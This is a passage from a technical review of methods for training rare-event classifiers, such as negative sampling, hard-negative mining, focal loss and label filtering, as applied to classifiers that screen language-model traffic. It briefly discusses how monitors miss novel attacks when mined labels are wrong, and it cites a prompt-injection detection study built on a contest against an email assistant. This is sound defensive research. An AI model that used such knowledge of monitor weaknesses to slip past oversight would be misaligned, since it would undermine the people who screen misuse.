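Most of this evidence comes from datasets in which positives are fairly common. According to *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018), published research typically covers 3 to 100 negatives per positive, or base rates of 25% to 1%. Such results may not extend to rarer positives. In *Tradeoffs in Resampling and Filtering for Imbalanced Classification*, Muther and Smith (2022) trained models to mark rare phenomena in English and Arabic texts and found that the choice of training examples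 mattered less as the base rate rose. Small differences at a base rate of 10% may therefore become large at 0.001%. They also found that, in highly imbalanced cases, filtering the test data with a first-pass search mattered as much as the choice of training data, which favours cascades.

Some experiments also discard negatives from the test set, which makes a classifier look far more precise than it would be in use. Stone and Arora (2017), in *Identifying Nominals with No Head Match Co-references Using Deep Learning*, trained networks to decide whether two phrases, such as "the plunge" and "the downturn", refer to the same thing. They had 8,010 positive pairs and more than 7.6 million negative pairs, and kept 2% of the negatives for both training and testing. In one set of results, the classifier flagged 531 of 1,090 positives and 424 of 20,696 negatives, a precision of 56%. With all the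 negatives restored and the same threshold, there would be about 50 times as many false positives, or 21,200, and precision would fall to 2.4%. Stone and Arora recognised this problem and describe using a much higher threshold for the full data.

Astronomers looking for a rare type of variable star had a similar problem. In *Automatic Catalog of RRLyrae from ∼14 million VVV Light Curves* (2020), training with one negative per positive looked clearly better than training with many. But the paper adds that a fairer comparison would test the classifiers on every source in a complete section of the sky.

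### Drawing new negatives for each epoch

The procedure for per-epoch resampling is as follows:

1. Keep every positive, and set aside a large pool of negatives.
2. Draw a random sample from the pool, with no negative appearing twice.
3. Mix the sample with the positives, shuffle them and divide them into batches.
4. Train the network on each batch once, which completes the epoch.
5. Return the sample to the pool and go back to step 2.

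Yang and Gerber (2024), in *Overcoming set imbalance in data driven parameterization*, describe a more general version in which each group of examples has its own sampling rate. They used it to train networks that imitate part of a climate model, where unusual wind patterns are rare but important.

In the procedure above, each draw is independent, so some negatives may repeat before others appear at all. The developer can instead shuffle all the negatives once, cut the list into parts that do not overlap, and use one part per epoch. No negative then repeats until the network has seen all the others. Yang and Gerber note that the number of epochs needed to cover the pool is one divided by the lowest sampling rate, rounded up. At a rate of 1%, that is 100 epochs. With independent draws, the network would have seen only about 63% of the pool by then.

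Suppose a developer has 1 million negatives and trains on 10,000 of them in each of ten epochs. The million include 20 harmless exchanges of one uncommon kind, such as questions from beekeepers about the acid they use to treat mites.

| | Fixed sample | Independent draws | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different negatives seen | 10,000 | about 95,600 | 100,000 |
| Average times the network sees each of them | 10 | 1.05 | 1 |
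| Chance of seeing at least one beekeeper | 18% | 87% | 88% |
| Expected number of different beekeepers seen | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Expected total exposures to beekeepers | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each figure in the first row is the pool size multiplied by the chance that a given negative appears at least once. For independent draws, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For a kind with 20 members, the chance of seeing none is 0.99²⁰ with a fixed sample, 0.99²⁰⁰ with independent draws and 0.9²⁰ with cycling.

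With all three methods, the network trains on a beekeeper's question twice on average. With a fixed sample, it usually trains on none, and occasionally on the same question ten times. With independent draws or cycling, it usually trains on one, two or three different questions. These two methods give the same average amount of training on each kind of negative as a fixed sample, but with more variety.

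Even a kind this small can push the false positive rate too high. In the ten-million illustration, the rate can be at most nine in a million for half of the flags to be correct. Beekeepers' questions make up 20 in a million of the negatives, so a classifier that flags all of them exceeds that limit even if it makes no other mistakes.

By the same calculation, for the network to have a 95% chance of training on at least one image of a given kind, the pool of 1 million must contain about 299 such images with a fixed sample, about 30 with independent draws and about 29 with cycling. The network may not learn much from one example, however, and even with cycling it has only about a 4% chance of training on at least five of the 20 beekeepers. To raise that chance, a developer has to train for longer, use more negatives per epoch or look for such cases deliberately.

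Resampling each epoch makes no difference if the developer trains for only one epoch, as some developers of language-model monitors do. Some programs for training probes load their data once and then make many passes over it, so they use a fixed sample unless the developer changes them. All three methods have the same keep rate in each epoch, so they use the same score correction.

### Balanced batches and repeated positives

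A developer can also fix the mix within each batch, for example at half positives and half negatives. Every batch then contains positives, but the variety of the negatives still depends on whether they come from a fixed sample, independent draws or a cycle through the pool.

In *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Skok Gibbs (2026) fine-tuned a network that reads DNA to predict which proteins regulate which genes. She discarded a share of the non-interacting pairs and trained on batches with equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs. To choose the share to discard, she trained for one epoch at each of several values and compared F1.

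In *Background Splitting*, Mullapudi and colleagues found that balanced batches did not improve ordinary fine-tuning. However, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images raised average precision from 28.4 to 38.3 and precision from 12.9% to 41.1%, while recall fell from 53.8% to 42.5%. They hypothesize that a larger batch is more likely to contain both positives and similar-looking negatives, so the network has to learn to distinguish them.

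Balanced batches can repeat the positives so often that the network may memorise them, and drawing new negatives does not prevent this. With 100 positives and 10,000 negatives per epoch, each positive has to appear 100 times per epoch, or 1,000 times in ten epochs. Yang and Gerber let rare wind patterns repeat up to 100 times per epoch, and one of their larger networks overfitted. Its errors on those patterns fell in the training data but rose in new data. Their other networks improved on the rare patterns with little or no loss on common ones.

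### Training several models on different negatives

EasyEnsemble, which Liu, Wu and Zhou proposed in 2009, also uses more of the negatives without enlarging any one training set. It trains several models, each on all the positives and a different random subset of the negatives, and combines their outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a response to the loss of accuracy that can result from deleting negatives.

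*DeepECMP* (2021) applies the same idea to neural networks that identify proteins found in the material between cells. Its system has 11 networks, each trained on the same positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives. The paper also tested training sets with one to five negatives per positive. Equal numbers gave high recall but many false positives, and adding negatives reduced both.

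Averaging several models makes the result depend less on which negatives the developer drew. Berthe, Druilhet and Léger (2023), in *Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods*, measured this with logistic regressions that predicted muscle injuries in a French football team. Their data had about 25 uninjured cases for each injured one. When they removed 30% of the uninjured cases at random, the standard deviation of AUC across 15 repetitions was 0.063. Averaging 20 models, each with its own random sample, cut it to 0.005. The average AUC improved only slightly. The test season had just 16 injuries, so the results are stronger evidence about stability than about accuracy.

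For uncommon kinds of negative, an ensemble helps less than resampling each epoch. Suppose the developer with 1 million negatives trains ten networks on 10,000 each, instead of one network for ten epochs. Together the ten samples may contain almost 100,000 different negatives, but each has only an 18% chance of including a beekeeper's question. On average, fewer than two of the ten will include one. If the networks trained without one give such questions high scores, the average score will stay high and the ensemble may flag them. Resampling each epoch trains a single network on all ten samples, although later epochs may partly undo what it learned from earlier ones. The ensemble also takes ten times as much compute to run on live traffic.

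### The comparison nobody seems to have published

The coverage calculation shows that a network sees more kinds of negative when the developer resamples, but not how much this lowers the false positive rate. The extra variety adds little if the network already handles beekeepers' questions correctly because it has seen similar ones from gardeners. The results in *Background Splitting* suggest that variety matters, but the experiment compared fixed samples of different sizes, not a fixed sample with a new one each epoch.

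No published experiment appears to compare fixed and per-epoch sampling for classifiers that screen language models while holding the total number of updates equal. Such an experiment would train a classifier with each method, using the same positives, keep rate and number of updates, and repeat each run with several random samples. It would then compare recall at the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The test set would have to be large, because a random set of 10,000 negatives has an 82% chance of missing any given kind of negative that makes up 20 in a million.

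## Object detection: training on the negatives the model gets wrong

A developer who draws new negatives for each epoch finds uncommon kinds only by chance. Researchers who build object detectors, programs that locate things such as faces or cars in photographs, have searched for difficult negatives since at least the mid-1990s.

### Thousands of windows, few objects

Early detectors moved a small window across an image and classified its contents at every position, then repeated the scan at other sizes because faces may be near the camera or far away. Almost every window is a negative, including those that cut a face in half. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background windows for each object. At that ratio, a detector that wrongly flags one background window in 10,000 produces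 about ten false alarms for each object. Many later detectors use a cascade. The first stage proposes one or two thousand regions that probably contain objects, which reduces the imbalance to around 70 to 1, and the second stage classifies them.

### The mining loop

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, had more negatives than they could store or process. They used a "boot-strap" procedure, now called hard-negative mining, to select the informative ones:

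1. Start with the faces and a small set of non-faces, which may be incomplete.
2. Train the classifier on this set.
3. Run the detector on random images and collect the non-faces that it mistakes for faces.
4. Add these to the training set as negatives and return to step 2.

If the images in step 3 contain no faces, every detection is a false alarm and nobody has to label it. In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used a similar method with a neural network, adding its false detections to the negatives while training continued. They therefore did not have to hand-pick negatives to represent everything that is not a face.

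Sung and Poggio's final training set had 4,150 faces, including mirrored and rotated copies, and 43,166 non-faces. The detector found 96.3% of the faces in 301 good-quality portraits, with three false alarms. In 23 more varied images containing 149 faces, it found 79.9%, with five false alarms. They did not train a version on random negatives for comparison, so these results don't show how much mining helped.

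Another of Sung and Poggio's experiments gives indirect evidence that near misses are useful. Their system compared each window with six typical face patterns and six non-face patterns that resembled faces. When they used twelve face patterns instead, recall on the varied images fell from 79.9% to 69.6% and false alarms rose from 5 to 74. The evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the classifier's features, not its training examples.

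Sung and Poggio also found that a large majority of negatives can reduce recall. A classifier that gave each window the label of the most similar training example detected only 65.1% of the faces in the portraits. They attributed this to non-faces outnumbering faces by about ten to one near the boundary between the two classes, so a new face there was likely to be closest to a non-face.

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) trained a pedestrian detector on random windows from photographs without people, searched the same photographs for false alarms, and retrained the detector with those added. Retraining improved detection by 5% at a false positive rate of one window in 10,000, but further rounds made little difference.

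Their classifier was a support vector machine, for which mining has a mathematical justification. It has zero loss on any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so removing such examples doesn't change the result. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a version of the loop that repeatedly drops these easy examples, adds hard ones, and produces the same classifier as training on the full dataset. The guarantee doesn't hold for classifiers trained with log loss, which is small but never zero for easy examples. Removing thousands of easy negatives can therefore change what such a classifier learns.

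### Mining within each batch

The original loop was too slow for deep networks. A network may need hundreds of thousands of small updates, and it learns nothing while it is frozen during each search for new negatives. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore searched within each batch instead, a method they call online hard example mining.

Each of their batches had two images, with about 4,000 proposed regions in total. The network computed its loss on every region, and the program removed regions that largely overlapped others with a higher loss. It then updated the network using only the 128 remaining regions with the highest losses. These could include objects the network had missed as well as background it had mistaken for an object. *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (2019) applies the idea to text by training on the 16 highest-loss negatives out of as many as 64.

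The standard method chose 128 regions at random, with objects in a quarter of them. It drew the background from regions that slightly overlapped an object, on the assumption that these would be harder. The table compares the methods on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 categories of object. The scores are average precision, averaged over the categories, from 0 to 100.

| Regions used for each update | Smaller network | Larger network |
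|---|---|---|
| 128 random, background overlapping an object | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| 128 random, any background | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| 2,048, easy and hard | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| 128 with the highest losses | 62.0 | 69.9 |

Mining scored 2.7 points higher than the standard method with the larger network. Training on 2,048 regions without selecting the hard ones gave 1.5 of those points, so more than half of the gain may not have required mining. Mining also slowed each update of the larger network from 0.6 seconds to about 1 second.

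Mining removed the need to choose a ratio of objects to background, because when either category is neglected, its losses rise until the program selects examples from it again. In the standard method, removing the fixed ratio lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every example but reduced the influence of the easy ones. Their detector, RetinaNet, has no proposal stage and classifies about 100,000 locations in each image. Let pₜ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, which is its score for a positive and one minus its score for a negative. Log loss is −log(pₜ), and focal loss multiplies this by another factor:

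focal loss = −(1 − pₜ)^γ × log(pₜ)

The factor is close to zero for examples the classifier already gets right with confidence. The developer chooses γ, and higher values shrink the loss of easy examples more. At γ = 0, the formula is ordinary log loss.

Suppose a batch contains 100,000 easy negatives with a score of 0.01 and ten hard negatives with a score of 0.9. With log loss, the easy negatives contribute about 1,005 to the total and the hard ones about 23, so the easy ones account for 98% of the loss. Focal loss with γ = 2 makes each easy negative's loss 10,000 times smaller but reduces each hard negative's loss by only 19%. The totals become about 0.1 for the easy negatives and 18.7 for the hard ones, which now account for more than 99% of the loss.

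Lin and colleagues tested each part of the method on COCO, a larger and more difficult collection of photographs. Their first attempt, with log loss, failed because training became unstable. They fixed this by setting the network's initial score for every location to about 0.01 instead of 0.5, which kept the background from producing a huge loss at the start. With that change alone, the detector reached an average precision of 30.2.

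They then tried giving positives more weight. Counting each positive three times as much as a negative raised average precision to 31.1, but a weight of 999 to 1 reduced it to 25.1. Weighting by rarity treats all negatives alike, whether they are easy or hard. Focal loss did better:

| γ | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 32.2 |

At γ = 2, the best results came from weighting positives a third as much as negatives. The focal factor had already removed most of the easy negatives' influence, so the positives no longer needed extra weight.

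With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online mining. When the mined batches had to contain three negatives for each positive, the best result fell to 31.1. Lin and colleagues do not report log loss on all locations for this network. The larger network added 2 points with focal loss, and a similar gain with log loss would have given about 33. Mining may therefore have been no better than training on all locations with log loss.

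Later work questioned whether detectors needed mining or focal loss. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews alternatives that do not rely on sampling. *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?* (2019) argues that imbalance hurts because it makes the classification updates the wrong size, not because the detector sees too many easy examples. With the size corrected, its detectors were trained on all examples and were more accurate than those that used mining or focal loss.

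Some current detectors avoid much of the problem by design. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that finds every object matching a short phrase. In training, Hungarian matching pairs each real object with one of the model's candidates, choosing the set of pairs that fits best overall. A separate presence score estimates whether the image contains the object. The model learns this score with log loss from images with and without the object, but learns to score individual candidates only from images that contain it. Each candidate's final score is its own score multiplied by the presence score. Separating the two scores significantly improved accuracy, especially in deciding whether the object was present.

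### How mining distorts the scores

Mining hard negatives can put a classifier's scores in the wrong order. Suppose traffic includes two kinds of exchange, and one in 1,000 of each kind is unsafe. The current classifier gives high scores to harmless exchanges of the first kind and low scores to harmless exchanges of the second. The developer keeps every positive, all the hard negatives and a random 1% of the easy ones.

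| | Hard kind | Easy kind |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being unsafe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Negatives per positive in traffic | 999 | 999 |
| Keep rate for negatives | 100% | 1% |
| Negatives per positive in training | 999 | about 10 |
| Score after retraining | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The retrained classifier ranks the easy kind far above the hard kind, although both are equally likely to be unsafe. Even if 5% of the hard kind were unsafe, the classifier would still rank the hard kind below the easy kind. A developer who set the threshold between the two scores would flag every exchange of the easy kind and miss every unsafe exchange of the hard kind.

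The developer knows both keep rates, so they can multiply the training odds by them to bring both scores back to 0.1%. This correction is impossible if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring negatives, because the keep rate for the easy kind is then zero. Training then does nothing to lower the classifier's scores on harmless exchanges of that kind, except through any resemblance they have to other negatives.

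Mining within each batch gives some protection against the network scoring easy negatives too highly, because when it does, their losses rise and the program selects them again. A set that the developer mines once and then freezes lacks this protection. But mining within each batch also changes the keep rates at every update, so the developer has no fixed keep rate for correcting the final scores.

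Focal loss distorts the scores differently. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the score that minimises focal loss is generally not the true probability. With γ = 2 and equal weights for both classes, that score is about 7% for examples with a true probability of 0.1%, and about 15% for those with a true probability of 1%. With only two classes, the distortion depends only on the true probability and preserves the order of the examples, so a known formula can convert the scores back if the classifier has learned the best score for each example. This gives focal loss an advantage over uncorrected mining for a developer who has all the labels and enough computing power.

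### Mixing, refreshing and recalibrating

The usual remedy is to combine mined negatives with random ones, which also worked best in the test on ByteDance's ads. The best evidence on the ratio comes from search and recommendation systems, which also have to pick a few relevant items from a huge collection. In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020), recall improved as the share of easy negatives increased, up to about 100 for each hard one.

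The same paper reports that selecting hard negatives within each batch raised recall by 8.38% in searches for people, 7% for groups and 5.33% for events. When it mined the whole collection, it used moderately hard negatives rather than the hardest. The highest-scoring negatives are the most likely to be mislabelled, so *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a system for finding document pages, excludes candidates that score at least 95% as high as the known match.

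A few hard negatives can improve a model substantially. *RecFlow* (2024), a study of video recommendations, replaced some random negatives with the same number of videos that the system had considered but not shown. Using one video rejected by an intermediate stage as a hard negative raised recall by 24.7% among the top 100 results and by 9.2% among the top 1,000. The larger gain at the top of the list is encouraging for screening classifiers, which flag only their highest-scoring examples. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) also mixes hard and easy negatives in adjustable numbers, using posts that a member saw but did not engage with as the hard negatives.

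The ratio of easy to hard negatives determines how much mining distorts a classifier's scores. Suppose one harmless exchange in 1,000 is hard. With 100 easy negatives for each hard one, mining keeps hard negatives at ten times the rate of easy ones. With equal numbers, it keeps them at 1,000 times the rate, so the uncorrected odds for the two kinds are wrong by a factor of 1,000 relative to each other. The ratio of 100 to 1 is not a rule for classifiers that screen language models, because they apply one threshold to all traffic, whereas search systems compare items for the same query.

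A developer who records both keep rates can correct for this, and can then choose the ratio that helps the classifier learn best.

A mined set also becomes outdated, because the retrained classifier makes different mistakes. Repeating the search finds the new ones. Dalal and Triggs gained little from repeating it, but they searched a fixed set of photographs. Live traffic changes, so a developer may have to keep mining even if a second round on the original data adds nothing.

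Developers can also recalibrate the classifier by fitting a curve to its scores on random traffic. A single increasing curve would leave the two kinds in the example in the wrong order, but separate curves could correct this if the developer can tell the kinds apart. *TAG* (2026) tests a similar correction on SAM 3, adjusting the presence scores by a different scale and offset for each category. This helped, but changing how the model used the category names to find objects improved the results further.

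Recalibration requires both positives and negatives, and a random sample of 100,000 exchanges may contain only one positive. The same sample is more useful for setting a threshold, which requires only negatives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms on the sample, enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value.

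## Paraphrase and passage search: why balanced text data fail at realistic base rates

A developer training an object detector gets negatives in their natural proportion, because every photograph contains thousands of windows without an object. People who assemble text datasets usually choose which negatives to label, and often label about as many negatives as positives. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested how classifiers trained on such data perform when positives are as rare as they are in practice.

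### Two tasks with very few positives

The first task is to decide whether two questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, mean the same thing. The second, WikiQA, is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. A working system must compare each new question with everything in its collection, and almost all of those pairs are negatives.

The original datasets contain only a small, selected part of these comparisons. The Quora dataset's compilers chose negatives by methods such as looking for questions on similar topics, and its training set has 124,625 positives and 132,796 negatives. WikiQA pairs each question only with sentences from an article that user clicks suggested was relevant. It has 1,040 positives and 19,320 negatives, a base rate of 5%, which is lower than Quora's but still thousands of times the realistic rate.

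Mussmann and colleagues therefore built new test sets from all possible pairs and treated a pair as negative unless the original labels implied otherwise. About one in 190,000 of the 8.5 billion pairs in the Quora test set is positive, as is about one in 57,000 of the 17 million pairs in the WikiQA test set.

Scoring billions of pairs would take too long, and a random sample gives a poor estimate of rare errors. In the paper's example, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a million negatives raises 10,000 false alarms across 10 billion negatives, but a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The team scored every pair of similar texts, where it expected most of the false alarms, and randomly sampled the rest. The same method would suit a screening classifier whose developer can pick out the suspicious part of the traffic with little computation.

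### What the original data left out

The team fine-tuned four language models on the original data. BERT had an F1 of 77.3% on Quora pairs chosen the same way as the training pairs, but its average precision on all pairs was 2.4% for both Quora and WikiQA.

At the threshold that gave 20% recall on Quora, BERT's precision was 3.0%, which implies a false positive rate of about 33 in a million. On a random test set of 60,000 negatives, the classifier would make about two such errors and look almost perfect.

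Many of the errors were surprising. BERT matched a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty problems, and a question about what gravy is made of with a sentence listing the ingredients of amaretto. Such pairs should be easy to reject, but the training data had many hard negatives and no ordinary ones like these.

The ratio of positives to negatives was not the main problem, since changing it mostly rescales the scores, which does not affect average precision. When the team trained the same BERT classifier with a similar ratio but random negatives, average precision on Quora rose from 2.4% to 16.4%.

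### Searching billions of pairs

Mussmann and colleagues then used active learning, in which a program chooses examples for people to label. Their main method was uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples with scores closest to 50%. The Quora training pool had 38 billion pairs, so a small random subset was unlikely to contain any uncertain pairs.

The BERT classifier described above, which the paper calls ConcatBERT, reads both texts together, so it has to process every pair separately. For the search, the team built a second classifier, CosineBERT. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores a pair by how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. It only has to process each text once, and standard software can then find the closest embeddings quickly. The procedure is as follows:

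1. Embed all the texts with an untuned BERT, and label the 2,048 most similar pairs.
2. Train CosineBERT on all the pairs labelled so far.
3. Find each question's nearest neighbours: 1,000 for Quora, or 100 for WikiQA.
4. Among these pairs, label those with scores closest to 50%. Label half as many again as in the previous round.
5. Return to step 2. Stop after ten rounds of labelling for Quora, or four for WikiQA.

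This resembles the mining loop for object detectors, but it collects positives as well as negatives and needs a label for every example it selects. The experiment simulated labelling by looking up labels derived from the original datasets. It used 232,100 labels for Quora and 16,640 for WikiQA, slightly fewer than the original training sets contain. Average precision reached 32.5% on Quora and 20.1% on WikiQA.

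### Better negatives or new positives?

Comparing these results with 2.4% overstates how much the new data helps on Quora, because the 2.4% came from ConcatBERT. The table shows CosineBERT's results with each training set.

| Training data | Quora positives | Quora average precision | WikiQA positives | WikiQA average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Original data | 124,625 | 15.4% | 1,040 | 2.2% |
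| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
| All positives, random negatives | 124,625 | 22.2% | 1,040 | 9.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

The original data already contained every positive in the training pool, so new positives cannot explain the gain over it. Uncertainty sampling found only about 70% of those positives and collected a similar number of negatives.

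Keeping all the positives but replacing the original negatives with random ones raised average precision by about 7 points on both tasks. Uncertainty sampling added another 10 or 11 points. Most of that gain probably came from its choice of negatives, although it also selected different positives, which may have been more informative.

For a developer who starts without positives, a large part of the benefit of uncertainty sampling is that it finds them. Labelling random pairs found only one positive in each task, and average precision stayed below 3%. Selecting the most similar pairs in a single round found more positives, but on Quora its average precision with all 232,100 labels was no better than that of uncertainty sampling with 16,640.

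The advantage of the mined negatives also depended on the classifier. The next table shows the two classifiers' average precision on Quora. In this comparison, the training sets with random negatives contain as many positives as uncertainty sampling found.

| Training data | CosineBERT | ConcatBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Most similar pairs, chosen once | 25.1% | 1.9% |
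| Random negatives | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Uncertainty sampling with CosineBERT | 32.5% | 8.9% |

ConcatBERT did nearly twice as well when trained on random negatives as on negatives that CosineBERT had selected. Mussmann and colleagues hypothesize that CosineBERT's design helps it reject unrelated pairs. If so, CosineBERT would rarely have selected such pairs because it had little need to train on them, but ConcatBERT did need them. A developer who uses a classifier that takes little compute to mine negatives for a different classifier should therefore add random negatives too.

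There is also evidence against active learning for tasks that don't involve pairs, which include most screening of language models. Mussmann and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Attenberg and Provost in which choosing positives and negatives separately at random beat active learning, mainly because a useful starting set was hard to find.

These results come from models with about 110 million parameters. A newer and larger model may reject unrelated texts without seeing any in training, so the gains may be smaller. A developer can check by testing the classifier on ordinary traffic.

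### When the hardest negatives are positives

Mussmann and colleagues had assumed that unlabelled pairs were negatives, so they checked some of the apparent false alarms by hand. Among similar Quora questions, 28% of ConcatBERT's apparent false alarms were real paraphrases. The share was 64% for CosineBERT trained on the original data and 68% for CosineBERT after uncertainty sampling. Each figure comes from 50 pairs. Correcting for these labelling errors raised the last classifier's estimated precision at 20% recall from 55.1% to 79.3%.

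A better classifier can therefore make mining more dangerous if nobody checks the labels. Suppose a developer labels everything as negative in the example log of 10 million exchanges, 100 of them positive. In a random sample, 0.001% of the labels will be wrong on average. But if the 1,000 highest-scoring exchanges include 90 of the positives, 9% of their labels will be wrong. With a weaker classifier, those 90 positives might be spread among the top 10,000 exchanges, and only 0.9% of the labels in that group would be wrong.

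Even 9% may understate the damage, because the errors are concentrated among real attacks. Suppose those 90 mislabelled positives use a new technique, and the developer has only ten correctly labelled examples of it. Nine in ten training examples of the technique are then labelled negative, so a classifier that recognises it will learn to give it a score of about 10%.

### Filtering with a stronger model

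Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *RocketQA* when training a system to find passages that answer a question. Their main dataset, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled answers per question, because annotators look at only a few search results. The team inspected highly ranked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% of the passages without a positive label were answers or highly relevant.

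Their search model, like CosineBERT, embeds questions and passages separately. To filter its hard negatives, they used a cross-encoder, which reads the question and passage together. This is more accurate but too slow to run on the whole collection. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train the search model with random negatives.
2. Train the cross-encoder on the labelled answers and on negatives drawn at random from the search model's top 1,000 results.
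3. Run the cross-encoder on the top search results, and keep a passage as a hard negative only if its score is below 0.1.
4. Retrain the search model with these hard negatives.

The team measured the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results. The score is 100 if a labelled answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Negatives | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Random | 33.3 |
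| Random and unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| Random and filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

Training with unfiltered hard negatives gave worse results than training without hard negatives. The cross-encoder removed the most passages near the top of the rankings, where unlabelled answers are probably most common.

*Condenser* (2021) reports a conflicting result. Its search models, including one based on ordinary BERT, improved with unfiltered hard negatives. The paper conjectures that its model had found better negatives, and notes that filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as mining. Developers should therefore measure the risk from mislabelled negatives, since the damage seems to vary with the model and the mining method.

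A filter of this kind could also clean the 1,000 highest-scoring exchanges in the misuse example. Suppose a stronger model confidently clears 80% of the 910 harmless exchanges but also 5% of the 90 positives. The developer keeps 728 real negatives and four or five mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 9% to 0.6%. The filter also discards 182 harmless exchanges that the stronger model was unsure about, which may be the most useful ones for training. The stronger model may also clear the attacks that the developer most needs to catch, such as those that use a new technique. With only 1,000 exchanges, human reviewers could check them all and would find 90 new positives.

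Another option is to use moderately hard negatives, as Facebook's search system did. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which chooses negatives ranked near the known positives. Its developers found these negatives more informative and less likely to be mislabelled.

### Relabelling with language models

Researchers now use general language models to correct the labels. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used a cascade of prompts to find mislabelled negatives and relabel them as positives. This improved how well two search models ranked their top ten results, scored out of 100, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a collection of search tests, and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, a second collection.

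The number of negatives relabelled or removed depends on the language model used. In *ARHN* (2026), Qwen3-32B changed an average of 1.6 negatives per query to positives and removed another 2.2, while the smaller Qwen3-8B changed 3.1 and removed 3.9. *ARHN* attributes the difference to mistakes by the smaller model, which sometimes relabelled only partly relevant passages as positives or removed useful hard negatives. A developer should therefore check a sample of the changes by hand before applying them to a safety dataset.

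### Safety training sets in 2026

Researchers still train safety classifiers on nearly balanced data. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that sorts prompts into harmful, harmless and uncertain. The system refuses harmful prompts immediately and handles uncertain ones with a slower, more careful method. The team trained the probe on 4,950 harmful and 6,000 harmless prompts, choosing similar numbers to prevent bias towards either class.

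The harmless prompts came from two general collections of instructions and conversations. Unlike the Quora data, this set includes ordinary negatives, but it has no deliberately chosen hard ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Fang and colleagues tested the system's usefulness on general conversation, maths problems and database queries, which would reveal few false alarms on questions like the nurse's.

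The balance also makes the probe's scores far too high for live traffic. If the two groups were random samples of harmful and harmless prompts, and the live base rate were 0.001%, a prompt that scored 99% would have about a 0.12% chance of being harmful. That might be enough to justify sending the prompt to the slower method, but not refusing it.

Some datasets have far fewer positives. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses records from a public contest in which participants attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of attempts in the first phase and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded. These are rates among attack attempts, so they are weak evidence of the base rate in ordinary email.

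Other developers generate hard negatives with a language model. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, trained a model to recognise passwords, medical records, malicious code and other sensitive or dangerous content. The paper calls 6,134 of its 78,358 training examples hard negatives, but these include dangerous documents that look safe. Of the 6,400 originally generated, only 2,500 were safe documents that looked dangerous, 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe, and 900 were borderline cases.

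The model wrongly flagged 2.0% of 250 safe documents, compared with 22% to 63% for commercial models that had instructions but no special training. To test what the training contributed, Dobrovolskyi compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one, not with a version trained without the hard negatives, so it is unclear whether the hard negatives reduced false alarms. A 2.0% false positive rate would also be high for routine screening. If one document in 1,000 were sensitive, at most about 5% of the flags would be correct.

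*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes a more systematic design for a prompt classifier. For each kind of harmful request, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intention. They also added a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts, because a classifier can raise false alarms on both kinds. The average false positive rate across seven public tests was 4.3% for the smaller of its two models and 3.5% for the larger. These rates reflect the whole design, so they do not isolate the effect of the matched prompts.

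*PIDS-Bench* includes an ablation in which most false alarms on harmless inputs from outside sources remained after training with hard negatives. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind did not solve the problem, nor did changing the threshold. No threshold gave any of the paper's own detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the outside inputs. The paper did not test hard negatives from sources similar to those of the outside inputs.

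## OpenAI's moderation classifier: choosing examples from production traffic

A developer whose product is already in use can take negatives from the traffic the classifier will screen. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for an early version of its moderation service. OpenAI has since released newer moderation models but has published much less about how it trained them.

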